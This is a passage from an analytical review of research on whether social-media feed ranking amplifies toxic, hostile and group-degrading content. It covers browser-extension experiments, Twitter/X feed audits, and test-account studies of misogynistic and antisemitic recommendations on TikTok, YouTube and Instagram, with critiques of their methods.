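All these studies count how many people reacted to a post but lack data on how many saw it. Suppose a ranker shows one post to 2,000 people and another to 1,000, and 2% of viewers share each. The first gets 40 shares and the second 20, although viewers were equally willing to share both. If the ranker already favours hostile posts, share counts will overstate their appeal. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much ranking contributed to their result. Audits such as that of Milli and colleagues avoid the problem, but they measure what a ranker shows rather than what holds people's attention. To find that out, researchers need to change what people see and measure how they respond.

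### An experiment that hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to test how hiding toxic text affects engagement. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text from 391 of them, chosen at random, typically within half a second of the text loading. Participants knew the extension might change pages, but nobody had told them the study was about toxicity.

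The extension hid posts, comments and replies that scored above 0.3 on the Detoxify classifier, about 7% of what the platforms offered. This cut the average toxicity of what participants saw by 73%. The platforms could not detect the hiding and kept offering both groups equally toxic material, so a change in ranking does not explain the results.

| Change caused by hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
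|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | no clear effect | −7% |
| Ads offered | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | not measured |
| Reactions and posts | −10% (weak evidence) | no clear effect | increase (weak evidence) |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear effect |

The loss of time on Facebook was small in absolute terms, at 1.3 minutes a day. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing, so a platform that hides toxic posts may lose some attention to its competitors. The evidence for lower engagement overall also depends on the statistical method. It is significant only at the 10% level when standard errors are clustered by participant.

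Still, this is causal evidence that toxicity holds attention, at least among people who use these sites on a desktop computer. It is weaker evidence about the actions that earn a post the most points. On Twitter, participants opened fewer comment sections, but there was no clear drop in how often they reacted or posted. The researchers suggest that people may be reluctant to like or repost toxic material because it looks like an endorsement.

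Hiding any 7% of a carefully optimised feed might make people use it less. The researchers found that the mix of topics barely changed, and they ran a second experiment that did not depend on anyone's feed. They asked 4,120 US adults to transcribe posts, each with a link to its comments. Some participants saw a post declaring hatred of Black people, and others saw the same post about Mondays instead. Those who saw the racist version were 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, compared with an average of 35%. A profane insult had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant across the whole sample.

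People who opened the comments did not necessarily enjoy the post. Participants who saw the racist version rated the posts they read as less entertaining (24 out of 100, compared with 35 among other participants). They also asked for 62 cents more to transcribe another hundred posts, though this difference did not hold up in every check. The result fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people keep engaging with things they don't value. It is the most direct causal evidence here on hatred of a minority, but it covers only one sentence and clicks to read comments, not replies or shares.

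Toxicity scores are an imperfect proxy for humiliation, but politely worded claims can still score high. Detoxify gave "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63, high enough that the extension would have hidden it.

Ranking is only one reason people share such material. Kalra (2025) studied hateful content about minorities in a trial on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Users who got a random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw than users who got the usual ranked feed.

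### How authors respond to likes and shares

Participants in the hiding experiment wrote less toxic posts on Facebook and Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they had written. Seeing less abuse evidently led them to write less of it. If that holds more widely, a ranker that promotes hostile posts also makes its users' own posts more hostile.

People also learn from the response to their own posts. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021). Users who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again. Two behavioural experiments with 240 people supported the idea that people learn from the feedback itself. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to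 such feedback.

Outrage at an injustice is different from content that humiliates a group. The study does not show that people who post learn to degrade minorities, though they could learn to post mockery in the same way if it earns more likes and shares.

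## Audits of what real users are shown

Several teams have recorded the feeds of volunteers who installed a browser extension to find out whether ranking shows people more hostile posts. The main audits cover Twitter (now X), where users can switch to a chronological feed, so researchers can compare the ranked feed with one that people really use.

### Two feeds for the same person

The audit by Milli and colleagues is the most detailed. They recruited 806 participants, all in the US, through an online crowd-work site between 11 and 27 February 2023. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the top ten ranked tweets, so that participants didn't see them early. On average, only 2.35 of these tweets were also among the ten latest from accounts the participant followed.

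Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, usually with the two feeds mixed together. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, and said how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right and said how it made them feel about people on each side. Some took part in several rounds, so the study has 1,730 pairs of feeds.

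According to the supplement by Milli and colleagues, the survey asked about hostility toward the left only if the participant had placed the tweet on the right, and vice versa. The team scored all non-political tweets as zero. A joke that degrades women would therefore count only if the reader considered it political, placed it on one side and saw it as hostile to someone on the other. The measure defines the out-group relative to the tweet's author, so an attack on the reader's own party also counts.

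### What the ranked feed contained

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD) of users' averages in the chronological feed.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Hostility toward the author's political out-group | +0.24 SD | – |
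| Reader's feeling toward their own out-group | −0.17 SD | – |
| Reader's feeling toward their own side | +0.08 SD | – |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

If users' averages followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 SD in anger would move a feed from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, and an increase of 0.24 SD in hostility would move it to about the 59th.

The team had registered its hypotheses in advance, and all the significant results held up after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. Readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. This contradicted one of the team's predictions, which was that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry because platforms test their rankers for whether users come back.

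Among political tweets, 46% in the ranked feed expressed hostility toward an out-group, compared with 38% in the chronological feed, a relative increase of 21%. If 20% of tweets were political in both feeds, a user would see about nine hostile tweets per hundred instead of eight. That is a modest change for one visit, but it would add up for someone who reads hundreds of tweets a day.

These results support the third premise of the case against engagement ranking, that ranking shows people more degrading posts than a baseline would, at least for hostility between political camps. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users, but the increase in hostility was significant for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. GPT-4's labels gave similar results, which suggests that participants' own sensitivities did not produce the increase.

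### Other reasons for the gap

The comparison measures the effect of Twitter's whole system, in which predicted engagement was only one part. Elon Musk had bought the company less than four months earlier, and an owner's influence is another possible explanation for what a feed contains. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* by using the same data to work out which accounts had gained from ranking. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179.

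Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since the takeover also gained, reaching an average of 1.5 more participants than otherwise similar accounts. Accounts that posted a larger share of "agitating" tweets, which stir up controversy or conflict, gained reach even after the team controlled for the accounts' political leaning, their verification and Musk's interactions with them. Accounts that posted more about politics lost reach, other things being equal, which suggests that the ranker promoted conflict rather than politics in general.

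One would expect that from an engagement objective, but the evidence is correlational, and the two explanations overlap because the accounts Musk interacted with were more agitating than a random selection of others. "Agitating" is also broader than "humiliating". One of Efstratiou and colleagues' examples, a claim that a politician is trying to destroy America, accuses someone without ridiculing them. The account that lost the most reach was The Onion, a satirical site, so ridicule alone did not guarantee more reach.

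Some of the gap between the ranked and chronological feeds may come from limits on frequent posters. The Associated Press appeared in the ranked feeds of 40 fewer participants than the chronological ones, and The New York Times in those of 33 fewer. News agencies post all day, so they fill much of a chronological feed. Any ranker that limits frequent posters will remove many neutral headlines, which raises the share of angry posts among those that remain, even if the ranker never predicts engagement. A comparison with a chronological feed cannot separate this effect from the effect of ranking by replies and likes.

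### What the viewers wanted

The audit also bears on the fourth premise, that operators, viewers or targets do not want the extra hostility. For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to be shown others like it. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks their feed. A company that looked only at time spent would therefore have missed the dissatisfaction with political tweets.

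This is evidence against the idea that the ranker gives people the political tweets they would choose on reflection. It is weaker evidence that they object to hostility, because the −0.18 SD is an average over all political tweets, including civil ones. The ranked feed also contained more posts from the other side, which made up 16% of its political tweets compared with 11% in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. Some participants may have disliked seeing any posts from the other side. When the team re-sorted the tweets by what participants said they wanted, hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

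The drop in readers' feelings toward their out-group is similarly ambiguous. A Democrat may think worse of Republicans after adopting the contempt in a post that ridicules them, or after feeling targeted by a Republican's post that ridicules Democrats. Either way, the survey measured the reaction to a single tweet, whereas Guess and colleagues altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant change in affective polarization.

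### Toxic posts from accounts people follow

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, studied 463 French volunteers who had heard about the project through newspapers, radio or Twitter ads. An extension recorded the tweets that appeared on the volunteers' desktop screens, and the team separately collected the tweets published by the accounts the volunteers followed as a baseline. The comparison included only tweets from those accounts.

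The team used Detoxify, the same classifier as in the hiding experiment, to find insults, threats and obscenities. About 2.2% of the tweets posted by accounts that participants followed were toxic. Between 14 January and 7 February 2023, the share on participants' screens was 48.7% higher (95% confidence interval 37.6% to 60.8%). About 3.3% of the tweets they were shown were therefore toxic, or roughly one more per hundred.

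Neither strangers' posts nor the choice of whom to follow can explain this difference. Amplification varied a lot between participants, and for some, the share of toxic tweets they saw was more than twice the share among tweets published by the accounts they followed. But people who followed more toxic accounts did not see consistently greater amplification. The explanation based on frequent posters still applies, since tweets from accounts that posted more than ten times a day appeared 22% less often than expected from how many there were.

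Bouchaud and colleagues also knew how many times people had seen each tweet, which most studies of likes and shares do not. Per view, toxic tweets got more than twice as many likes and replies as other tweets, but 10% to 20% fewer retweets and quotes. Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes, so the higher reply rate supports the second premise, that degrading posts earn more of the heavily weighted actions. The lower retweet rate also fits the reluctance to share toxic material that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggested. Counting views does not fully solve the problem of selection, though, because an insult's reply rate will rise if the ranker is good at finding people who will answer it.

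Higher reply rates did not always go with wider reach. Tweets with the highest reply rates, above 1.67% of views, appeared in participants' feeds 97% less often than expected. The team suggests that Twitter stops recommending popular tweets to make room for newer ones. Timing may also matter, because the researchers calculated reply rates weeks after the tweets were posted, while the ranker had to predict them when a tweet was new.

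An earlier round of the audit, with 101 participants between 9 December 2022 and 9 January 2023, measured the amplification of toxic tweets at 32.0%. The figure rose to 48.7% within weeks, which could reflect changes at Twitter or a different mix of volunteers. Each figure covers only a few weeks of one company's system, at a time when its new owner was changing it quickly. Neither measures how people change what they write in response to ranking.

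### Posts that conflict with users' values

In September and October 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the For You and chronological feeds of 715 US users of X, formerly Twitter. They set quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the sample resemble the country. Their Stanford-led study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), is the source of the claim that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

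The researchers asked people what they valued in life rather than asking about individual posts. They used a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that covers 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for all people. A language model trained on human ratings then labeled each post by which of these values it expressed. Using only posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated how the values in a post related to its chance of appearing in the For You feed.

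X amplified posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society. It played down posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for all people. The team compared participants' own values with the values expressed in posts using a rank correlation, which is +1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. Participants' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that roughly suited them. The correlation with the values that X amplified was −0.15. Participants did not seem fully aware of this, since they thought X's choices were closer to their values than the data showed.

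The conflict was mostly among Democrats. The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, and in a preregistered replication it was −0.199 and +0.037. The Democratic result was stable. The Republican correlation changed sign, but both values are so close to zero that the change means little. Morosini and colleagues found a gap in the same direction using test accounts and measuring toxicity instead of values.

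Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the conflict. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, whichever party they supported. The posts they replied to matched their values less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). If Democrats reply to posts to argue with them, and the ranker counts those replies as interest, as in the worked example, it will show them more posts like those.

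Little data supports this explanation. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, and only 961 interactions, from 149 people, had value labels. If that share holds for the labeled interactions, the comparison between parties rests on about 65 replies. The researchers argue that replies matter because X has given them up to 27 times the weight of a like, but that ratio comes from the 2023 code, and the weight in autumn 2024 is unknown.

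The study is also observational, so it did not test whether changing how much people replied would change their feeds. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein would not speculate about why Democrats fared worse, but mentioned that X may carry more right-wing content or that Democrats may engage more with posts they disagree with. The first possibility could explain the difference without a feedback loop, because if X promotes posts about tradition and security to everyone, they will suit conservatives better than liberals. The feedback explanation has support from X's former head of product, who said publicly that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait.

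Conflicting with a reader's values is different from humiliating a group. A courteous post about obeying rules may conflict with one reader's values, while a cruel joke about migrants may fit another's. On the fourth premise, the study shows that X's ranking departs from what many viewers care about, but not that they would reject the posts it promotes, since someone who values tolerance may still want to know what intolerant people are saying.

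### Targets other than political opponents

These audits measured partisan hostility, general toxicity or values, so they provide little evidence about content that targets women, Jews or migrants. The results apply to other groups only if people respond to contempt for those groups as they do to contempt for a rival party.

Researchers have learned more about misogyny from people who donate their viewing histories. For *Inside the manosphere*, published in May 2026, the men's health charity Movember recruited 142 men aged 16 to 25 in Australia, the UK and the US, who shared their TikTok data. According to Movember's summary, researchers hand-coded 2,414 videos drawn at random from the past month of viewing. They put 0.87% of the videos, or about 21, in a category that covers explicit misogyny, hate speech, violence and dangerous health behaviour. Explicit misogyny therefore made up at most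 0.87% of the sample.

Another 4.89% promoted what the researchers call masculine status, linking manhood to wealth, dominance and emotional toughness. This larger category could include contempt for women that avoids open abuse, but also videos about getting rich, so the percentages do not measure how much of the content is humiliating.

Even a small share of harmful videos can mean regular exposure for heavy users. *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a report by Analysis & Numbers for Denmark's Ministry of Digitalisation, found that the heaviest tenth of TikTok users among its donors watched an average of 895 videos a day. If 0.87% of those videos fell into Movember's most harmful category, such a user would see about eight of them a day. The Danish report estimated that 2% of the TikTok videos and 1.8% of the YouTube videos in its donors' feeds were potentially harmful,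 a category that combines violent and discriminatory content. The 219 donors were mostly young and had chosen to take part, so the figures do not represent Danish users in general.

Movember says that young men do not necessarily look for this material and that "the algorithm takes them to it". Its data cannot confirm the claim about the algorithm. A viewing history lists the videos someone watched but not those a different ranking would have offered, so there is no baseline for calculating an amplification ratio. The 0.87% rate could be higher or lower than what the men would have seen in an unranked feed.

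The researchers accepted this limitation because, as VOX-Pol's *We analysed the TikTok history of 142 men* explains, social media companies criticise studies that use dummy accounts for not reflecting what real users experience. Real histories avoid that criticism, but they mix the platform's choices with years of the user's own. With a new account, researchers know all the information the platform has had to base its recommendations on.

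## Test accounts shown contempt for women, Jews and other groups

Researchers, charities and journalists have opened new accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram to see how soon each platform recommends videos that degrade a particular group. Most of these tests concern women or Jews, so they are more relevant to humiliating content than the audits of partisan hostility are. But each test seems to have used only a handful of accounts, and in most of them the testers watched or liked the hostile videos, which changes what a feed shows next.

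### Contempt for women

*Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024), a Dublin City University study, used ten accounts on ten blank smartphones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts. On each platform, two accounts represented boys aged 16 and 18 with conventional interests. Two more represented boys of the same ages who were curious about the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups. The fifth was a control, on which the researchers did not seek out any particular content.

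Each account went through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos. Between rounds, a researcher entered a search term, then watched and liked the top five results. The searches on the conventional accounts were football, gaming, gym tips, "hot girls", men's mental health, comedy and the video game Call of Duty. The searches on the other accounts included "feminist owned", "red pill" and the manosphere influencer Andrew Tate. During the rounds, the researchers watched only a few seconds of most videos, but they watched and liked any that were racist, anti-feminist, hostile to LGBTQ people or from the manosphere.

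All eight non-control accounts received what the team calls toxic content within 23 minutes, the fastest in under two. In the last round, toxic videos made up 76% of recommendations on TikTok and 78% on YouTube Shorts, according to the report's key findings.

In those percentages, "toxic" covers conspiracy theories, right-wing commentary and "alpha masculinity" (videos that present manhood as dominance, wealth or stoicism) as well as misogyny. The published 76% and 78% also differ from the averages in the report's own tables, which are 72% and 74.5%. The published figures are the same as those for the 18-year-old manosphere-curious accounts.

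| Account | Misogyny or anti-feminism, all 400 videos | Misogyny or anti-feminism, last 50 | All toxic content, last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 16, conventional | 15.5% | 6% | 88% |
| TikTok, 18, conventional | 1.5% | 6% | 64% |
| TikTok, 16, manosphere-curious | 4% | 10% | 58% |
| TikTok, 18, manosphere-curious | 12.3% | 54% | 76% |
| YouTube Shorts, 16, conventional | 10.5% | 28% | 60% |
| YouTube Shorts, 18, conventional | 12% | 14% | 72% |
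| YouTube Shorts, 16, manosphere-curious | 41.3% | 70% | 88% |
| YouTube Shorts, 18, manosphere-curious | 31.8% | 48% | 78% |

On average, misogynistic or anti-feminist videos made up 19% of the last round on TikTok and 40% on YouTube Shorts. Over the whole experiment, they made up 8.3% and 23.9%.

In the first round, before any account had searched for anything, the platforms recommended 400 videos to the eight accounts. Of these, 14 were toxic, and coders classed only one as misogynistic or anti-feminist. The accounts received the rest of the misogynistic videos after they began searching and liking. The report gives no results for the two control accounts, which would have shown whether the platforms recommended such videos without the searches and likes.

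UCL and the University of Kent's *Safer scrolling* (2024) found a fourfold rise in the share of misogynistic videos that TikTok recommended to test accounts. The researchers interviewed young people who engaged with or produced radical content online, and used the interviews to define several types of teenage boy who might be vulnerable to such content, such as one who looks for videos about loneliness. They then opened accounts for each type and watched the recommended videos for seven days. According to the University of Kent's *Social media algorithms amplify misogynistic content to teens*, the misogynistic share rose from 13% to 56% after five days. The team counted videos as misogynistic if they objectified women, showed sexual harassment or tried to discredit women.

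The university's summary omits the number of accounts and videos used to calculate these percentages, so one unusual feed could account for much of the rise. The starting share of 13% is also far above the one video in 400 from Dublin. Either the two teams counted different things, or the interests given to the London and Kent accounts had already shaped their feeds.

In November 2026, ActionAid published a similar test on Instagram in Italy in *Suggerito per te* ("Suggested for you"). De Juliis (2026) describes the method in *A un ragazzo bastano 9 minuti per trovare il primo video sessista*. ActionAid's researchers created four profiles and used two of them only for scrolling. On the other two, one male and one female, they searched for a topic, watched the first three videos to the end, liked them and returned to Instagram's suggestions. Whenever a sexist video appeared, they watched all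 of it and liked it too.

The researchers first searched for football on the male profile. After 15 videos and five likes, Instagram recommended a video about the "alpha male". The first openly misogynistic video came after 9 minutes and 45 seconds, by which time the researchers had also searched for video games and finance. It was the 122nd video, so they had spent an average of less than five seconds on each. A boy who watched each for 20 seconds would have taken about 40 minutes to reach it.

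By the seventh session, 47 of the 50 videos recommended to the male profile promoted rigid gender roles or discriminatory messages, again a broader category than misogyny. The female profile received gentler pressure to conform, through videos about cleaning, diets and botox. De Juliis reports no figures for the two profiles used only for scrolling, which are the natural comparison. ActionAid says that misogynistic content can reach people who have never searched for it. The male profile's results support this claim about searches, but the researchers had liked the sexist videos it was shown.

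### Contempt for Jews

The Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, tested whether Instagram recommends antisemitic videos to people who show no interest in them. According to Israel National News' *New report* (2026), its researchers opened one wellness account and one fitness account, and engaged only with mainstream, non-political content. They recorded what Instagram showed them in 45-minute sessions on three consecutive days. They classed more than 32% of 59 videos on the wellness account, and 24% of 71 on the fitness account, as coded or explicit antisemitism.

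These shares amount to about 19 and 17 videos. The group also counted 17 antisemitic videos in the fitness account's session on the third day, so that account's total apparently all came from one session. The wellness account was shown antisemitic videos in its first session.

Both percentages cover only "classifiable" videos. Sessions of 45 minutes on three days would normally contain far more than 59 short videos, so the researchers may have left many out. If they did, antisemitic videos made up a smaller share of everything Instagram recommended.

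For *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), researchers at the Nexus Project, which studies antisemitism, used a new account that followed only Instagram's official account. They searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first video was an AI-generated scene of Jews in a synagogue apparently worshipping the Antichrist. In less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic.

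The group's key findings describe this feed but omit how many videos it contained and how the researchers spent the hour. According to the full guide, as quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, they had been "watching a series of antisemitic Reels", Instagram's short videos. This gave Instagram plenty of reason to predict that the account would watch more.

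Meta, which owns Instagram, said the guide contained "both factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations". It added that violations of its rules on hateful conduct had remained consistent since 2025, the year it loosened its moderation. That does not contradict the test, because Meta's statement covers all its platforms and only content that breaks its rules, whereas the Nexus Project described what one account received after an hour of watching antisemitic videos.

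In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*, Harrison Dupré (2026) then repeated the test with a new account, searching for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The first results mixed hateful memes with ordinary posts, such as a travel video about beautiful synagogues. The reporter liked and followed nothing, but tapped on some antisemitic posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour.

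Meta replied that creating an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". The objection is somewhat persuasive for the later feed, since few people curious about Judaism would browse one antisemitic account after another. It is much weaker for the first search results, because a pupil doing homework on Judaism might have typed the same words and would have seen hateful memes before showing any interest in them.

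### Transgender people, Muslims and migrants

The same test accounts also received content showing contempt for groups the researchers had not set out to study. In Dublin, the feed of the conventional 16-year-old TikTok account first showed anti-feminist videos, then switched abruptly to right-wing and anti-transgender ones after about an hour. By the last round, 78% of its videos were in the "reactionary right" category. Baker and colleagues say that most such content on both platforms was anti-transgender material and US political commentary, but they do not count the two separately.

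The Dublin accounts received hardly any openly racist or anti-immigrant videos, although the codebook's "reactionary right" category covered both. The researchers suggest that manosphere influencers avoid such material because they have become more ethnically and religiously diverse and want a wider audience. A feed can therefore fill with contempt for women and transgender people without filling with contempt for migrants. The choice of searches may explain the result, since none of them concerned immigration.

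The reporter Harrison Dupré searched Instagram only for terms related to Judaism, but saw antisemitic posts alongside calls to take the vote away from American women and posts that disparaged Muslims and Black people. This was one feed, and the posts were not counted, so we can't tell how common they were. The Dublin codebook does not mention disabled people, so coders had no category for mockery of them.

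### Which of these videos humiliate?

Some of the videos plainly fit the definition of humiliation content. In one from Dublin, the influencer Hannah Pearl Davis complains that an average man can now get only "an ex hoe" or "a born again virgin". Speakers in other videos called women "304", which looks like "hoe" on an upside-down calculator. A toxicity classifier could easily miss this term. The manosphere-curious accounts on YouTube Shorts received many podcast clips in which male hosts "destroyed" female guests in argument. These clips include all three parties in Klein's triangle, with the viewers as witnesses. Another title that the researchers quote, "Non-binary person owned", suggests similar entertainment based on humiliating a different group.

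Other videos express an ideology without ridiculing anyone. One video recommended to a TikTok account presents a wife's submission to her husband's leadership as a Christian duty. Many women would find that insulting, but the video treats submission as a virtue rather than making women look contemptible. The "alpha masculinity" category is even further from humiliation. It includes a retired Navy SEAL telling viewers to work harder, and men showing off expensive cars. Some of these videos do express contempt, but for poor people, or "brokies", rather than for women.

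Even the misogyny category includes both videos that degrade or dehumanise women and any that stereotype them or oppose feminism, so a calm argument against gender quotas would count. The 8.3% and 23.9% are therefore upper limits on the share of videos that coders classed as degrading to women, and the true shares could be much lower.

The Italian researchers met the same difficulty. Silvia Semenzin, a co-author of the ActionAid report, told De Juliis about a slide that showed a woman with the message that she was a distraction and that men should concentrate on their goals. Semenzin considered it borderline because it presented women as an obstacle. After the researchers engaged with it, openly hostile videos had begun to appear by the third round.

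Antisemitic content differs because it often presents Jews as powerful and sinister rather than ridiculous. One video in Harrison Dupré's feed claimed that Jewish elites had sunk the Titanic to take over the US Federal Reserve. It invites fear and hatred more than laughter, though it still portrays Jews as contemptible. Flattering edits of Nazi soldiers may not show or mention Jews. The Antichrist video degrades Jews most directly, since it portrays their worship as monstrous.

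Much of a post's meaning also lies outside its words, in the images and comments. The Nexus Project describes a tutorial on raw milk with antisemitic images, and creators who keep their posts vague while commenters supply the hatred. Human coders who watch the whole video and read the comments can recognise such material better than the text classifiers that most large audits use.

### Few accounts and no baseline

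A test with a single account can show that a platform will recommend this kind of content soon after the user shows some interest. This finding matters most for the accounts that the Dublin team registered to 16-year-olds. Toxic videos made up 47% of what the conventional 16-year-old account received on TikTok and 38% on YouTube Shorts, so neither platform's protections for minors kept them out.

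These tests give only a rough idea of how much of this content a typical boy would see. Misogynistic or anti-feminist videos made up 15.5% of one conventional TikTok account's feed and 1.5% of the other's, although the two accounts differed only in age and handset. Each like affects later recommendations, so a chance difference early on can grow, and 400 videos from one account are far from being 400 independent observations. If the four TikTok accounts were a random sample of boys, the 95% confidence interval around the 8.3% average would run from zero to about 19%.

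Real viewing histories suggest that feeds like those of the test accounts are unusual. Explicit misogyny made up at most 0.87% of the TikTok videos in Movember's sample, roughly a tenth of the Dublin average. Movember's category was narrower in some respects, and a few boys in its sample may have had feeds like those in Dublin despite the low average. Still, the test accounts show what happens when someone likes every such video, which few viewers do.

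None of the published results includes a chronological baseline. New accounts follow few people or none, so a chronological feed would be nearly empty and would give no basis for calculating an amplification ratio.

The coders also knew what the studies were looking for. In Dublin, the researchers' judgement affected the result twice, because they decided during each session which videos to like and later which to count as toxic. A researcher with a broad idea of toxicity would click "like" on more videos, receive more of the same and then code more of them as toxic. The team tested its codebook for agreement between coders but does not report how often they agreed. A better check would be to have people who did not know the study's purpose code a mixture of videos from test accounts and other feeds.

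ActionAid campaigns for women's rights and the Combat Antisemitism Movement campaigns against antisemitism, and campaign groups have little reason to publish a test that found nothing. But Ireland's Department of Justice paid for the Dublin study and a public research council paid for the one in London and Kent, and both studies found the same rapid rise. Selective publication probably makes the rise look faster and more common than it is, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

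### How liking fills a feed

The rapid rise may not be evidence that ranking favours contempt, because the researcher's own likes could produce it even if the ranker were neutral. Suppose a ranker fills each feed in proportion to the account's past likes and does nothing else to promote degrading videos. The account starts with the equivalent of 50 likes, one of them for a degrading video, so one of its first 50 recommendations is degrading. In each round of 50 recommendations, the researcher likes every degrading video, along with five harmless search results. The degrading share then rises from 2% in the first round to 14% in the fifth and 34% in the eighth. If the researcher liked every chess video instead, the share of chess videos would rise at the same rate.

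The imbalance in likes was much greater in Dublin than in this example. The conventional 18-year-old account on YouTube Shorts received 261 toxic videos, and the researchers' rule was to like every such video. They liked only 35 search results on that account. A ranker that gave extra weight to recent likes, but none to hostility itself, would produce an even steeper rise.

The Combat Antisemitism Movement's accounts are stronger evidence, because the researchers engaged only with mainstream videos. But they may have paused on antisemitic videos to record or classify them, and Instagram may have counted that as interest. Instagram may also have recommended the videos because they resembled what the accounts were meant to like. The Nexus Project found antisemitic content aimed at people interested in natural health and men's fitness, and toxic videos in the Dublin study often carried hashtags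 such as "motivation" and "mindset". A ranker that only matched videos to topics would recommend some of these videos to people interested in self-improvement.

Weak moderation also explains part of the result. Andrew Tate's own accounts were inactive during the Dublin study, but he appeared 582 times in the videos recommended on YouTube Shorts, mostly because other users had reposted clips of him. A platform that banned Tate but left those clips up would recommend them under many different ranking rules.

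To isolate the effect of the engagement objective, researchers could run pairs of accounts through the same routine. They would press "like" on every misogynistic video shown to one account and on every video about a harmless subject shown to the other. The harmless videos would have to be as common at the start as the misogynistic ones, and as interesting to real viewers. If, across many pairs, misogynistic videos filled the first feed faster than harmless videos filled the second, the ranker would be promoting misogyny more than the researchers' likes alone would explain.

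## Larger test-account audits and findings of no effect

Tests with a few accounts cannot show whether ranking favours contempt or only repeats what the tester has liked. Larger audits can better distinguish the two by comparing the ranked feed with a baseline, or by having accounts give likes to harmless videos as often as to contentious ones. The largest audit of X found more toxic posts in its ranked feed than in its chronological one. On TikTok and YouTube, most of the larger studies found weaker effects or none, and in some of them recommendations led away from contentious material.

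### X's two feeds, read by software agents

The audit by Morosini and colleagues ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The team wrote 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, by combining census demographics with political types defined by the Pew Research Center. For each post, the language model GPT-4o selected whether to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it, based on the persona's description. All accounts with the same persona had the same instructions, so the researchers could change the age, location or gender shown to X without changing how the account behaved.

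Of the 1,120 accounts planned, only 826 passed X's verification, and these recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts. The paper's abstract gives the planned number.

| Posts | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Relative change | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
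| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

The ranked feed contained about 15 more toxic posts per thousand than the chronological feed. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 14 personas. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase is 14.4% to 69.7%, or about 6 to 27 extra posts per thousand.

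The ranked feed had about 45 more polarizing posts per thousand, partly because it was more political overall. If every polarizing post were political, they would have risen from 37% to 43% of political posts, a relative increase of 16%. Milli and colleagues found a similar increase, 21%, for hostile posts among political tweets in 2023.

Amplification of toxic posts was already 37.9% on the accounts' first day and barely changed afterwards, so it did not require a long history of likes. In the small tests, by contrast, most of the misogynistic videos appeared only after researchers had begun searching and liking.

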